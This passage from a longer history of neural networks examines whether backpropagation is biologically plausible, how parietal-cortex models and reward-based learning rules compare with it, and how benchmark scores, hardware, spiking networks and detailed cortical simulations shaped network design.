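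Stephen Grossberg of Boston University was an early critic of backpropagation as a model of the brain. His *Competitive Learning* (1987) compared it with several other models of cognition, including his own adaptive resonance theory. His later review explains that the network computes its error in one place, while the weights that must change are at the ends of pathways elsewhere, and the model has no pathway along which the required information could naturally flow between them. As error signals travel down, they must be multiplied by the weights of the upward connections. Rumelhart and colleagues had written that their weight changes could "easily be implemented by local computations in parallel hardware". That claim and Grossberg's objection can both be true, because an engineer can build a connection that carries signals in both directions using one stored weight, while ordinary chemical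 synapses work in only one direction.

An approximate match may not be enough either. Suppose w₂ were −0.8 instead of 0.8, with everything else unchanged. The hidden activity is still 0.5, but the output is now −0.4 and its error −1.4. The hidden unit's error signal becomes −1.4 × −0.8 = 1.12, so w₁ should decrease, whereas before it should have increased. At the synapse that w₁ represents, the input is 1 and the receiving cell's activity is 0.5 in both cases, so a rule that uses only those two quantities would change w₁ the same way in both. Yet neuroscientists have usually proposed rules of this kind, which rely on the correlation between activity on the two sides of the synapse (Montague and Sejnowski, 1994).

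The errors in the chain can also be negative, but a firing rate cannot. A cell that reports errors has to convey both their size and whether they are too low or too high. Cells could do this by firing above or below a resting rate, or paired groups of cells could each carry one sign. Even so, the same hidden cell would have to handle its activity on the way up and its error signal on the way down without mixing them. The downward calculation is also different. Each unit passes its sum through the curve f on the way up, but on the way down it multiplies by the slope that f had during the forward pass, so doubling the error at the output doubles every error signal below it.

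Timing is a further obstacle, because backpropagation runs in two phases. A computer can finish the forward pass, freeze the activities, sweep backwards, change the weights and only then accept the next input. Quanta Magazine lists this among the main reasons for doubting that brains use the method, because living tissue cannot easily separate the phases. An animal's eyes keep moving, so its input can change before the error returns. If the input to the chain had dropped to 0 by the time the error of −0.48 arrived at w₁, the product would be 0 and w₁ would not change. Each synapse would therefore need some trace of its earlier activity, and the errors would have to return without disturbing ongoing activity. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, still contrast these repeated passes and synchronised updates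 with learning in brains, which researchers believe to be local and continuous.

The trained network can also break biological rules. In the symmetry detector, every input unit excites one hidden unit and inhibits the other with equal strength. This violates Dale's principle, for which Montanari and colleagues report consistent evidence in the cortex. Gradient descent changes a weight's sign whenever that lowers the loss, and nothing in the procedure keeps a unit's outgoing weights all positive or all negative.

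This last objection is the easiest to meet. A designer can fix the sign of each unit's outputs, or add an inhibitory unit that relays the signal, without changing the learning procedure. Signed errors look manageable with some extra machinery. Weight transport and the two phases are harder, because they require information to be in a particular place at a particular time, and in 1989 nobody knew of a circuit that put it there. Crick's "unlikely" seems about right given what was known, since his argument rested on the lack of a known mechanism and one could still be found. Researchers have since looked for substitutes that avoid these requirements, mostly after 2014.

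Grossberg also listed 17 differences between backpropagation and adaptive resonance theory in 1988. For example, backpropagation needs a teacher to supply the correct output on every trial. A network trained this way can also suddenly lose old knowledge when it learns something new, because all inputs pass through the same weights and nothing protects the ones that still matter. Adaptive resonance theory was Grossberg's own, so his list may deserve a slight discount. Most of the differences concern how well each method learns, and engineers can compensate for such weaknesses, for instance by mixing old examples with new ones. Weight transport, by contrast, would be an obstacle for a brain however well the method performed.

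### Units like those of the parietal cortex

While critics argued that brains could not learn by backpropagation, a network trained with it turned out to resemble area 7a, in the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys, rather well. People with damage to the parietal cortex can often see normally but cannot reach accurately for what they see. The usual explanation is that this region relates what falls on the retina to the position of the body. Because the eyes move in the head, the same spot on the retina can correspond to many places in the world.

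Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe both the recordings and the network, which also appeared in *Nature* that year. In the recordings, monkeys with their heads held still looked at each of nine points on a screen while a light flashed at a fixed place on the retina. If a cell cared only about the retina, its response would be the same each time. For most of the cells it was not. One cell responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The part of the retina that the cell responded to stayed the same, while the direction of gaze turned the response up or down. Andersen and Zipser modelled this as a product,

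A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

where A is the firing rate, W the cell's response to a flash at each place on the retina, and G a gain that depends on gaze. For many cells G was close to a flat, tilted plane. They tested whether the background of the room could explain the effect, using darkness for many recordings and prisms that changed the gaze without moving the background on the retina. In 11 of the 12 cells they tested with prisms, the effect survived.

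They never found a single cell that responded to one location relative to the head regardless of gaze direction. A moderate response from one cell might result from a well-placed flash with an unfavourable gaze, or the reverse, so the light can be located only from the responses of a population of cells with differently tilted planes. One would hardly guess such a strange code in advance.

David Zipser found the network almost by accident. In January 1987 he was using backpropagation to train a network to add two vectors, the position of a spot on the retina and the direction of the eyes. If the spot falls 10° to the right of the centre of gaze and the eyes point 20° to the left, the spot lies 10° to the left of straight ahead. Zipser's network had a hidden layer, although a network without one can approximate this sum well.

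In the published version, 100 input units covered the retina in a ten-by-ten grid and four more gave the eye position. The output units gave the position relative to the head. After about 1,000 trials the average error had fallen to about 8°, the spacing between neighbouring retinal units, and it kept falling. The hidden units then behaved much like the cells in area 7a. Each responded to a fixed and often large part of the retina, and the direction of gaze scaled that response in a roughly planar way. These gain fields developed even though the loss had no term for them.

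Andersen and Zipser described their comparisons between the network's hidden units and real cells as qualitative, and several features of the design made a match more likely. They modelled the inputs on cells recorded in area 7a, so part of the resemblance was built in. The network reproduced three different relations between a cell's background firing and its response to the flash, but in different versions, with trainable thresholds, fixed thresholds or a different output format. Finding a setting for each pattern is closer to fitting the data than to predicting it. Some real cells had very irregular receptive fields with several peaks. The trained network seldom produced such fields, which looked more like those of its hidden units before training. In addition, 22% of the recorded cells had gain fields with a peak in the middle instead of a plane, which the model never produced.

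The remaining 78% of the cells had planar gain fields, the unusual part of the code. Other researchers applied the same approach to other circuits, including the reflex by which a leech bends its body away from a touch, and again found hidden units that resembled real cells. Before this work, many had assumed that only networks close to real cortical physiology could produce response patterns as complex as those of parietal neurons.

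The result also fits poorly with the idea that hard tasks force networks and brains to become similar. Adding two vectors is easy, and many quite different networks could do it. The inputs, the layered design and the kind of units probably explain much of the similarity here.

Andersen and Zipser suggested that the cortex transforms coordinates by the same computation that their network had learned through backpropagation. Their claim was about the finished circuit, and they did not conclude that monkeys use backpropagation. To test the claim, they proposed making the model more like the brain, for example by using Hebbian learning or sending errors through reciprocal pathways, and checking whether the same code still appeared.

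### The same units from a reward signal

*A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation* (Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, 1991) took up that test, after their 1990 conference report, *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*. The 1991 paper kept the task and the three-layer design but changed the learning rule. Every unit in the network received the same reward r, between 0 and 1. This replaced the separate error for each output unit that backpropagation carries backwards through the weights. The reward was 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for an answer more than 80° off target.

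The hidden and output units in this network were random. Unit i fired (xᵢ = 1) with a probability pᵢ set by its weighted input, and otherwise stayed silent (xᵢ = 0). With xⱼ for the signal arriving from unit j, each weight then changed by

Δwᵢⱼ = ρ r (xᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ + ρλ (1 − r)(1 − xᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ

Here ρ is the step size, typically 0.3, and λ, typically 0.01, keeps the second term small. The first term makes the unit's latest output more likely, in proportion to the reward. The second makes the opposite output more likely when the reward was low.

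The first term can move a weight in the right direction, on average, without any backward path. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and a unit with an input of 1 fires with probability 0.6, and the network earns a reward of 0.9 when the unit fires and 0.1 when it does not. When the unit fires, the term is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108. When it stays silent, the term is 0.3 × 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.018. Weighted by how often each happens, the average change is about +0.058, so the unit becomes more likely to fire. In general, the average change is ρp(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards. Because the unit fires at random, the correlation between its firing and the reward gives an estimate of the gradient.

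Every term in the rule except r is available at the synapse, and r is the same everywhere. Mazzoni and colleagues pointed to evidence that small clusters of neurons send signals to entire cortical areas, as broadcasting r would require. They also described how a monkey might compute the reward by looking at or reaching towards the target and registering how far off it was. No part of the brain would need a signal specifying the correct activity of each output cell. They did not present the network as a literal model of neurons, only as closer to mechanisms that neuroscientists had proposed and partly demonstrated.

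The network trained with the reward rule learned the task to any required accuracy. Its learning curve was much noisier than that of a similar network trained by backpropagation, but the two took comparable times to converge. In roughly 200 simulations, backpropagation got stuck in a local minimum about 5% of the time and the reward rule less than 1%. Both networks handled new combinations of gaze and retinal position well when the target was at a location from the training set, and less well when it was at a new location.

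The hidden units again had large, irregular receptive fields and mostly planar gain fields, and they resembled the recorded cells about as closely as those in the backpropagation model did. The two networks learned different individual weights, but Mazzoni and colleagues could move the weights learned for a given training pattern from either network into the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy on that pattern. They concluded that the properties came from the layered architecture and from training towards a target, and were not specific to backpropagation.

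A network's units can respond like neurons in the brain even if the network learned in a way that no brain could. Planar gain fields in a hidden layer are not evidence that the cortex uses backpropagation, since a quite different learning rule also produces them. Likewise, Crick's objection that the brain cannot learn by backpropagation, even if correct, does not discredit Andersen and Zipser's account of how area 7a represents space, because their claim was about the trained network, not how it learned.

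Both learning rules in the experiment follow the gradient of the same kind of score, backpropagation exactly and the other rule by a noisy estimate, and the networks shared their inputs and layout. The experiment therefore does not show that every learning rule would have worked. A purely Hebbian network, for example, would have had no way to take the target into account. Mazzoni and colleagues showed that a network could learn by following an estimate of the gradient, without the biologically awkward computation that backpropagation requires.

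An engineer comparing the two curves would have had little reason to switch from backpropagation to the reward rule. At this network size, the reward rule reached the same accuracy in about the same time, but less smoothly, and an engineer did not need its advantages. The gap was likely to widen in larger networks. When every unit receives the same reward, each has to detect the effect of its own choice against the random choices of all the others, which gets harder as the number of units grows. Backpropagation calculates each unit's contribution directly, whatever the size of the network.

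## 1989–2026: How benchmark scores chose the design

After 1989, engineers settled most questions about neural networks by comparing scores. A group trained two designs on the same data, tested both on examples not used in training, and based its next network on the one that scored higher. Other groups copied that design and modified it. Researchers dropped biological features that lowered the score, and usually dropped harmless ones that took effort to keep, because each new network started from the last successful design rather than from the brain.

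Engineers inherited the procedure along with the designs. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), by Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, describes a network of about 1,000 units that learned from 7,291 small images of digits. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarks that the 1989 paper reads like a modern one 33 years later, with its dataset, architecture, loss function and error rates on training and test images.

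### Shared weights and rectified units

Cells in the visual cortex that detect the same kind of edge in different places each have their own synapses, and no known mechanism keeps those synapses equal. LeCun's convolutional network made the corresponding weights equal by design, much as Fukushima's neocognitron had copied weight changes across positions. A 5-by-5 patch fits into a 16-by-16 image in 144 positions, so sharing weights reduces their number from 3,600 to 25. The network can then detect a stroke anywhere in the image after learning it in one corner, which helps when there are only a few thousand examples.

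*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) describes a network in which LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained every connection by backpropagation. Earlier work by John Denker, one of the co-authors, had used hand-chosen constants in the first few layers. The new network had a 1% error rate on postal digits when it could reject about 9% of them as too doubtful. LeCun and his co-authors justified the design by the task, since a 7 is a 7 wherever it sits in the image, and did not rely on its resemblance to the visual cortex.

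The next big change was to the curve f inside each unit. The logistic curve of 1986 has a slope of at most 0.25, and a much smaller one when the sum is large. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer, so eight layers shrink an error signal to at most 0.25⁸, or about 0.000015, of its original size unless large weights compensate. The rectifier has a slope of exactly 1 whenever the unit is active. Its output, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot be negative, but it keeps rising with its input, whereas a real neuron's rate levels off.

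*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network, now known as AlexNet, that combined rectifiers, shared weights and a great deal of computation. It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. In a side experiment on smaller images, a network with rectifiers reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped activation function. On data from the 2010 ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 17.0% of test images. The team's entry in the 2012 contest, which combined several such networks, had an error of 15.3% on the same measure, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about two years, nearly all the leading entries were convolutional networks.

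### Residual connections and attention

Deeper networks did better until they were too deep to train well. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass the activity through unchanged, but gradient descent was not finding that solution.

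They therefore added a shortcut around every few layers, so that a block with input x outputs

x + F(x)

where F is whatever the block's own layers compute. To leave the activity alone, the block now only has to bring F close to zero, which is much easier than learning to reproduce x. Error signals can also travel back along the shortcut without shrinking. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and a combination of networks up to 152 layers deep won the 2015 contest with a top-five error of 3.57%.

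The cortex also has connections that skip areas, but they run through synapses that change the signal. A monkey recognises an object in roughly a tenth of a second, which leaves time for perhaps about ten stages of neurons, far fewer than 152 layers. Brains probably get some of the benefit of depth by sending activity through the same circuits repeatedly.

For language, the main rival was the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and folds each into a state of fixed size. Brains also hold a limited summary of the recent past, and people who have just read a page remember its gist and only a few exact phrases. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, keeps a separate list of numbers for every word it has read and consults all of them each time. Each word produces a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value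 (the content it passes on). With these stacked in tables Q, K and V, the operation is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a row of matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a word's scores against three stored words are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the word receives a mixture made up mostly of the first word's value. A word a thousand places back is as easy to reach as the previous one.

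On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The previous best was more than 2 points lower. The transformer also needed much less training time, because a computer can work on all the words of a training text at once. But the transformer compares every word with every other, so a 1,000-word text takes a million comparisons.

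How much of the transformer's design came from the brain is disputed. Etter counts attention among the features that deep learning took from human perception. Adam Marblestone, who argued in 2016 that neuroscience and machine learning should find common ground in cost functions, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the transformer "owes little to the brain". The name "attention" comes from psychology, but no known neural circuit stores a text word for word and searches all of it at every step, and the engineers did not need one to design the transformer.

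### Recurrent dynamics and fixed signs

When transformers replaced recurrent networks, artificial networks lost one of their more brain-like features, a state that persists and changes over time. Gradient descent had never handled such states easily, because backpropagation through a recurrent network multiplies the error signal by the same weights at every time step. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves 0.00003 of the signal after 100 steps, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* notes that the loops in networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells can also become unstable or start to oscillate. Persistent state has since returned in structured state-space models, which engineers designed to handle long sequences efficiently. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026),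 a survey of such designs, observes that networks now compute in many different ways, but that the methods for training them have changed much less.

Dale's principle, which gives each neuron's outputs a fixed sign, is the best case for measuring how much biological realism reduces performance. In *Learning better with Dale's Law* (2023), Li, Cornford and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify handwritten digits that arrived one row at a time. The error rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for networks whose units had fixed signs than for ordinary ones.

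Dividing the units into excitatory and inhibitory groups hurt performance more through the starting weights than through the fixed signs. When Li and colleagues froze the signs of an ordinary network's weights, its error rose by only 0.7 points. A weight matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different patterns of activity. The division produced a few very large singular values, which distort both activity and gradients at every time step. An ordinary network that started with the divided network's singular values lost 1.5 points, and a divided network that started with the ordinary network's singular values recovered about 2.

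A different arrangement avoided the loss by placing inhibitory cells between groups of excitatory ones. The net effect of one excitatory cell on another is then its direct excitation minus the inhibition it causes through the inhibitory cells. If the direct weight is 0.5 and the indirect route contributes 0.8, the net effect is −0.3, without violating the rule. These networks learned as well as ordinary ones on all four tasks that Li and colleagues tried.

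*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which training decides which units excite and which inhibit. The network matched an ordinary one on 20 cognitive tasks and forgot less when trained on tasks one after another. At CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience conference, a speaker proposed replacing gradient descent's additive step with one that multiplies each weight by a positive factor, so that no weight can change sign.

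Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, went further and found a gain in accuracy. They replaced each unit with a pair of channels that carry the positive and negative parts of a difference, a little like the retinal cells that respond to light and to dark. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, their five-layer convolutional network classified 42.3% of images correctly, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network with the same number of hidden channels. Their learning rule gives the same weight changes as backpropagation if the feedback weights match the forward ones, so the gain presumably comes from the paired channels.

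The advantage of fixed signs does not fit easily with a simple account in which engineers drop only what fails to help. But the networks were small, and much larger ordinary networks score well above 42% on the same images, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasts in larger networks. For most of the period, the evidence available to engineers was that fixed signs made networks worse. The researchers who found out why wanted fixed signs for other reasons.

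### Spikes with a substitute slope

In a common model of a spiking neuron, the voltage leaks away over time. Suppose the voltage halves at each time step, the input adds 0.6, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches 1. The voltage goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, the neuron fires, and subtracting the threshold leaves 0.05. The output is either 0 or 1, so its slope as a function of voltage is zero almost everywhere, as it was for the threshold units of the 1960s.

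*Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) reviews the surrogate gradient, which gets around this by using two different functions. In the forward pass, the neuron still either fires or stays silent. In the backward pass, the computer uses the slope of a smooth curve centred on the threshold. One choice is a slope of 1 minus the distance from the threshold, or zero if that is negative. If the threshold is 1, a neuron at 0.9 that should have fired has a slope of 0.9, so the weights of its active inputs rise and it may fire next time. A neuron at −2 has a slope of zero, so its weights don't change. The resulting gradient is not the true one, but it usually points in a useful direction.

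The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then replace its units with spiking neurons. Early conversions needed hundreds or thousands of time steps before the firing rates were accurate enough. *QKFormer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists ImageNet results that show how the two methods developed. The energy figures are theoretical estimates for classifying one image.

| Network | Method | Time steps | Accuracy | Energy (mJ) |
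|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMP (VGG-16) | Converted to spikes | 2,048 | 73.09% | not given |
| MST (Swin-T) | Converted to spikes | 512 | 78.51% | not given |
| SEW-ResNet-152 | Spiking, surrogate gradient | 4 | 69.26% | 12.89 |
| Spikformer | Spiking, surrogate gradient | 4 | 74.81% | 21.48 |
| QKFormer, 224-pixel images | Spiking, surrogate gradient | 4 | 84.22% | 38.91 |
| QKFormer, 384-pixel images | Spiking, surrogate gradient | 4 | 85.65% | 113.64 |
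| Swin-B, 384-pixel images | Ordinary transformer | 1 | 84.50% | 216.20 |

QKFormer is a transformer whose queries and keys consist of spikes. Its early layers add up the query spikes for each image patch and pass on the patch's key spikes only if the sum is high enough. This avoids comparing every patch with every other. The network also merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper, a method that had already worked in ordinary vision transformers. When both were trained on ImageNet alone, QKFormer with 65 million weights was more accurate than an ordinary transformer with 88 million. Ordinary networks trained on extra images had already passed 90% accuracy.

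Time plays a small part in these results. With a single time step, when a spike is just an output of 0 or 1, QKFormer scored 81.69% on the smaller images, and the other three steps added about 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues trained it on eight ordinary Nvidia graphics processors, and the energy savings would appear only on a chip that skips the work for neurons that do not spike. Spikes thus returned in a design taken from transformers, trained with a gradient computed from a curve that the neurons do not follow. By 2026 several other spiking transformers had also passed 80%, according to *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026).

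Oh and Lee (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, make the dependence on ordinary networks exact. Let y be a neuron's recent firing rate, with older spikes counting for less. At each time step it changes by

y ← y + (1/τ)(s − y)

where s is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it does not, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. They prove that these steps always pull y towards the output of a matching unit in an ordinary network, one with rectifiers capped at 1. If the input settles, the remaining gap is at most 1/(τ(1 − γ)), where γ, which must be below 1, reflects how strongly the neurons drive one another. With τ = 20 and γ = 0.5 the gap is at most 0.1. A larger τ narrows it but makes the neurons slower to follow a change.

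Oh and Lee train the ordinary network by gradient descent and then swap in the spiking neurons, so the accuracy comes from the ordinary network. The spikes reduce computation when the input is a stream such as video, because each frame is much like the last and the network only has to update what has changed. The leak is essential for this because neurons without one take smaller and smaller steps and eventually stop following the input. Spiking neurons, like dendritic branches, are worth more when the score also counts the amount of computation.

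### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known explanation for why elaborate designs keep losing. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that rely on human insight. In chess, large-scale search beat programs built on knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat models of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers abandoned methods based on edges and hand-designed features. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods, above all search and learning, because systems modelled on how people believe they think eventually stop improving.

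The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing, among other things, that convolution itself came from human insight, since people designed it to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton does accept convolution and certain invariances in modern networks. The failed approaches he cites were built on theories of chess, speech and vision, not on mechanisms copied from neurons. Marblestone extends the lesson to brain-inspired details, but a brain also learns from experience by general means, so the essay alone is not a reason to reject a brain-like learning rule that scales.

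Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives a rival explanation, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Her main example is deep networks, whose algorithms existed by 1989. Ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, so deep networks became practical only when researchers started using graphics processors built for video games. In 2012 a Google group used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Hooker also cites capsule networks, an alternative design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on specialised ones. She adds that brains learn by local updates, so networks trained by global updates may not be the only way forward.

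Each account explains AlexNet, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how a losing idea would have done on other hardware. But some biological features suit a graphics processor better than others, which allows a partial test of these accounts.

Engineers left out Dale's principle, which fixes the sign of each neuron's outgoing connections, because early networks that obeyed it scored worse than ordinary networks and improved versions mostly only matched them. Neither hardware nor computing time explains the omission, since a network that obeys the principle performs the same kind of matrix multiplications as any other and the rule adds little computation.

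Graphics processors are poorly suited to spiking networks. They normally do the multiplication whether or not the neuron fired, and running a network for four time steps takes roughly four times the computation. Hooker's explanation is strong here but incomplete, because neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a spike arrives, have existed for years. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that these chips do not by themselves provide a way to train large networks.

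A recurrent network must finish one step before starting the next, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle, while a transformer represents the whole past as matrices that the processor can multiply at once. Some state-space models, which are also recurrent, became competitive after their designers found ways to compute their steps in parallel. This looks more like Hooker's account than Sutton's, since the "methods that leverage computation" that succeeded were those suited to the available hardware.

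Hardware has also changed to suit the winning designs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) stresses that researchers can influence which chips manufacturers build. Graphics processors happened to suit neural networks, but the specialised chips that followed were designed for them, because neural networks already had paying customers. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and few companies will invest that much in an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same process could now favour transformers over rivals such as diffusion models for text. The early fit between graphics processors and neural networks may have been luck, but each success since has made brain-like alternatives more expensive to try.

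### Ideas from neuroscience that raised scores

When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the order they fired along the route. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games used a similar idea. It stored each screen with the action taken, the reward and the next screen, and trained on random draws from this store. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so training on them in order would keep adjusting the weights to fit whatever was on the screen. Random draws break up the sequence, and the store lets the network learn from each experience many times.

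In a 2015 follow-up, DeepMind's system averaged about 317 points in the game Breakout with replay and about 10 without it, a much larger effect than any loss or gain from fixed signs. But the system took only the general idea of replay from the hippocampus. It stored exact copies of up to a million recent frames and sampled them with equal probability, which no animal does. The brain was also not the only source of the idea, since the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used replay in 1992.

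The Atari system also used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward whenever the next prediction turns out higher or lower. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it partly from theories of how animals learn by conditioning. It later helped neuroscientists explain the activity of some dopamine neurons, which behave much as the method's error signal does.

Etter argues that most breakthroughs in AI owe something to the brain, and that failed attempts often reflect how little researchers understand about biology. The argument has some merit, but it is hard to disprove, since any failure can be blamed on a misunderstanding. In each success, engineers took a principle from the brain, rebuilt it in whatever form scored best, and trained the result by gradient descent.

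### Brain-inspired models in 2025 and 2026

As of August 2026, the largest systems all still relied on backpropagation or close relatives of it, according to Al Mubasher and Awad. Several recent models are nevertheless presented as brain-inspired. SpikingBrain, which a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, is a family of large language models with spike-like signals. Its designers converted the trained weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer from Alibaba, so much of the models' ability came from conventional training.

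In 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has two modules that work at different speeds, by analogy with fast and slow processing in the cortex. With only 27 million weights, it solved about 40% of the puzzles in a public test set of ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle has a hidden rule for transforming coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, measured 32% on a private set, still remarkable for so small a network. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, it got about the same score. Most of the benefit came from training the network to refine its answer repeatedly.

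Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then dropped the analogy with the brain. Her Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, uses a single network with 7 million weights and scored about 45% on the public puzzles. The Sapient model had calculated its gradient from only the last step of its reasoning, a choice its designers defended partly as more biologically plausible. Jolicoeur-Martineau instead passed the gradient back through a full cycle of reasoning steps. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, that change alone raised her model's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

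## 2005–2025: Simulating brain tissue without a training goal

While engineers chose designs by score, some neuroscientists measured the parts of a piece of brain, put the measurements into equations and ran the equations on a computer to see what happened. This method has no loss function, because nobody specifies what the model should achieve. Researchers test whether the model's activity matches recordings they did not use to build it. Neuroscientists call such a model mechanistic because its parts and numbers stand for measured parts of a nervous system.

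### How much of a neuron to simulate

The most detailed models rest on equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after recording from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The cell's membrane holds electric charge, and charged atoms cross it through channels that open and close with the voltage. For sodium the current is

I = g m³h (V − E)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing, and g measures how easily it flows when every channel is open. The variables m and h run from 0 to 1 and describe the channels' gates. When the voltage rises, m rises within a fraction of a millisecond, so sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further. Then h, which reacts more slowly, falls and shuts the channels, while potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down. The equations produce a spike without an explicit threshold.

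A multi-compartment model divides a cell's branches into hundreds of short pieces and solves equations like these in each piece. It can reproduce dendritic spikes but requires a lot of computation. A simpler model reduces the computation by using one set of equations for the whole cell. Eugene Izhikevich simplified the equations further, and he and Gerald Edelman used the result in an early model of the whole human cortex with 22 basic types of neuron. According to *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, the cortex model produced several rhythms seen in human brain recordings but was extremely sensitive to its starting state.

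The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron drops the channels altogether. It is the most common simplified neuron that still has a state lasting through time, as Al Mubasher and Awad note, and its voltage follows a single equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

E is now the resting voltage, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V jumps to a reset value.

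Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the resting and reset voltages are both −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, and the current is strong enough that RI is 25 millivolts. If V is −60, it rises at (−10 + 25)/20 = 0.75 millivolts per millisecond, so a one-millisecond step takes it to −59.25. It reaches the threshold after about 22 milliseconds, and the neuron then fires about every 32 milliseconds. If RI were 15 millivolts, the voltage would settle at −55 and the neuron would never fire. The spiking neuron described earlier, whose voltage halved at every step, is a coarse version of this one.

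### A piece of rat cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, aiming to eventually reconstruct a whole mouse brain in a computer. *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented a digital reconstruction of a block of the cortex that handles touch in a young rat. The block has a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres and contains about 31,000 neurons, each with a full tree of branches. The team sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and layer, and into 207 types by shape, layer and firing pattern.

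The 55 types allow 3,025 pairings of a sending type with a receiving type, and experimenters had measured only a small share of them. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes the rule the team used to fill in the rest. Software placed the digital cells in the block and found the places where an axon came close to a dendrite. It then removed some of these candidate contacts to fit biological limits, such as the number of synapses in a typical connection and the density of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form. This left about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses, or roughly 1,200 synapses per neuron.

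Markram and colleagues then varied the calcium concentration in the simulated tissue. At a concentration typical of experiments on brain slices, the whole tissue fired in synchronised bursts. At lower concentrations, closer to those in a living brain, the firing became irregular, with a sharp transition between the two states. In the irregular state, some cells closely followed the activity of the whole population while others largely ignored it, as other researchers had found in recordings from live animals.

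The paper's abstract states that the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". Nobody adjusted the network to match those experiments, but the team had fitted its models of individual cells to electrical recordings. Later versions needed adjustment at the network level too. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* uses a version with 211,712 neurons that lacked most of their synapses, because most of a cortical cell's inputs come from outside the simulated block. Its builders replaced the missing inputs with random noise injected into every cell body. They used an algorithm to choose noise levels at which the network fired slowly and irregularly and responded realistically to a brief touch of a whisker.

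Adjusting a simulation to match measurements from brains is optimisation, even though the network has no task. In *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, the responses of about 210,000 simulated neurons to a whisker flick closely match recordings from live animals, layer by layer. Because the model had been adjusted to respond realistically to whisker stimuli, this match is weaker evidence than a prediction from a model without that adjustment. The model still allows experiments that are hard to do in an animal. The researchers ran the same stimulus through two versions of the tissue with different wiring between cortical cells, to find out which features shape the signal that electrodes pick up on the scalp.

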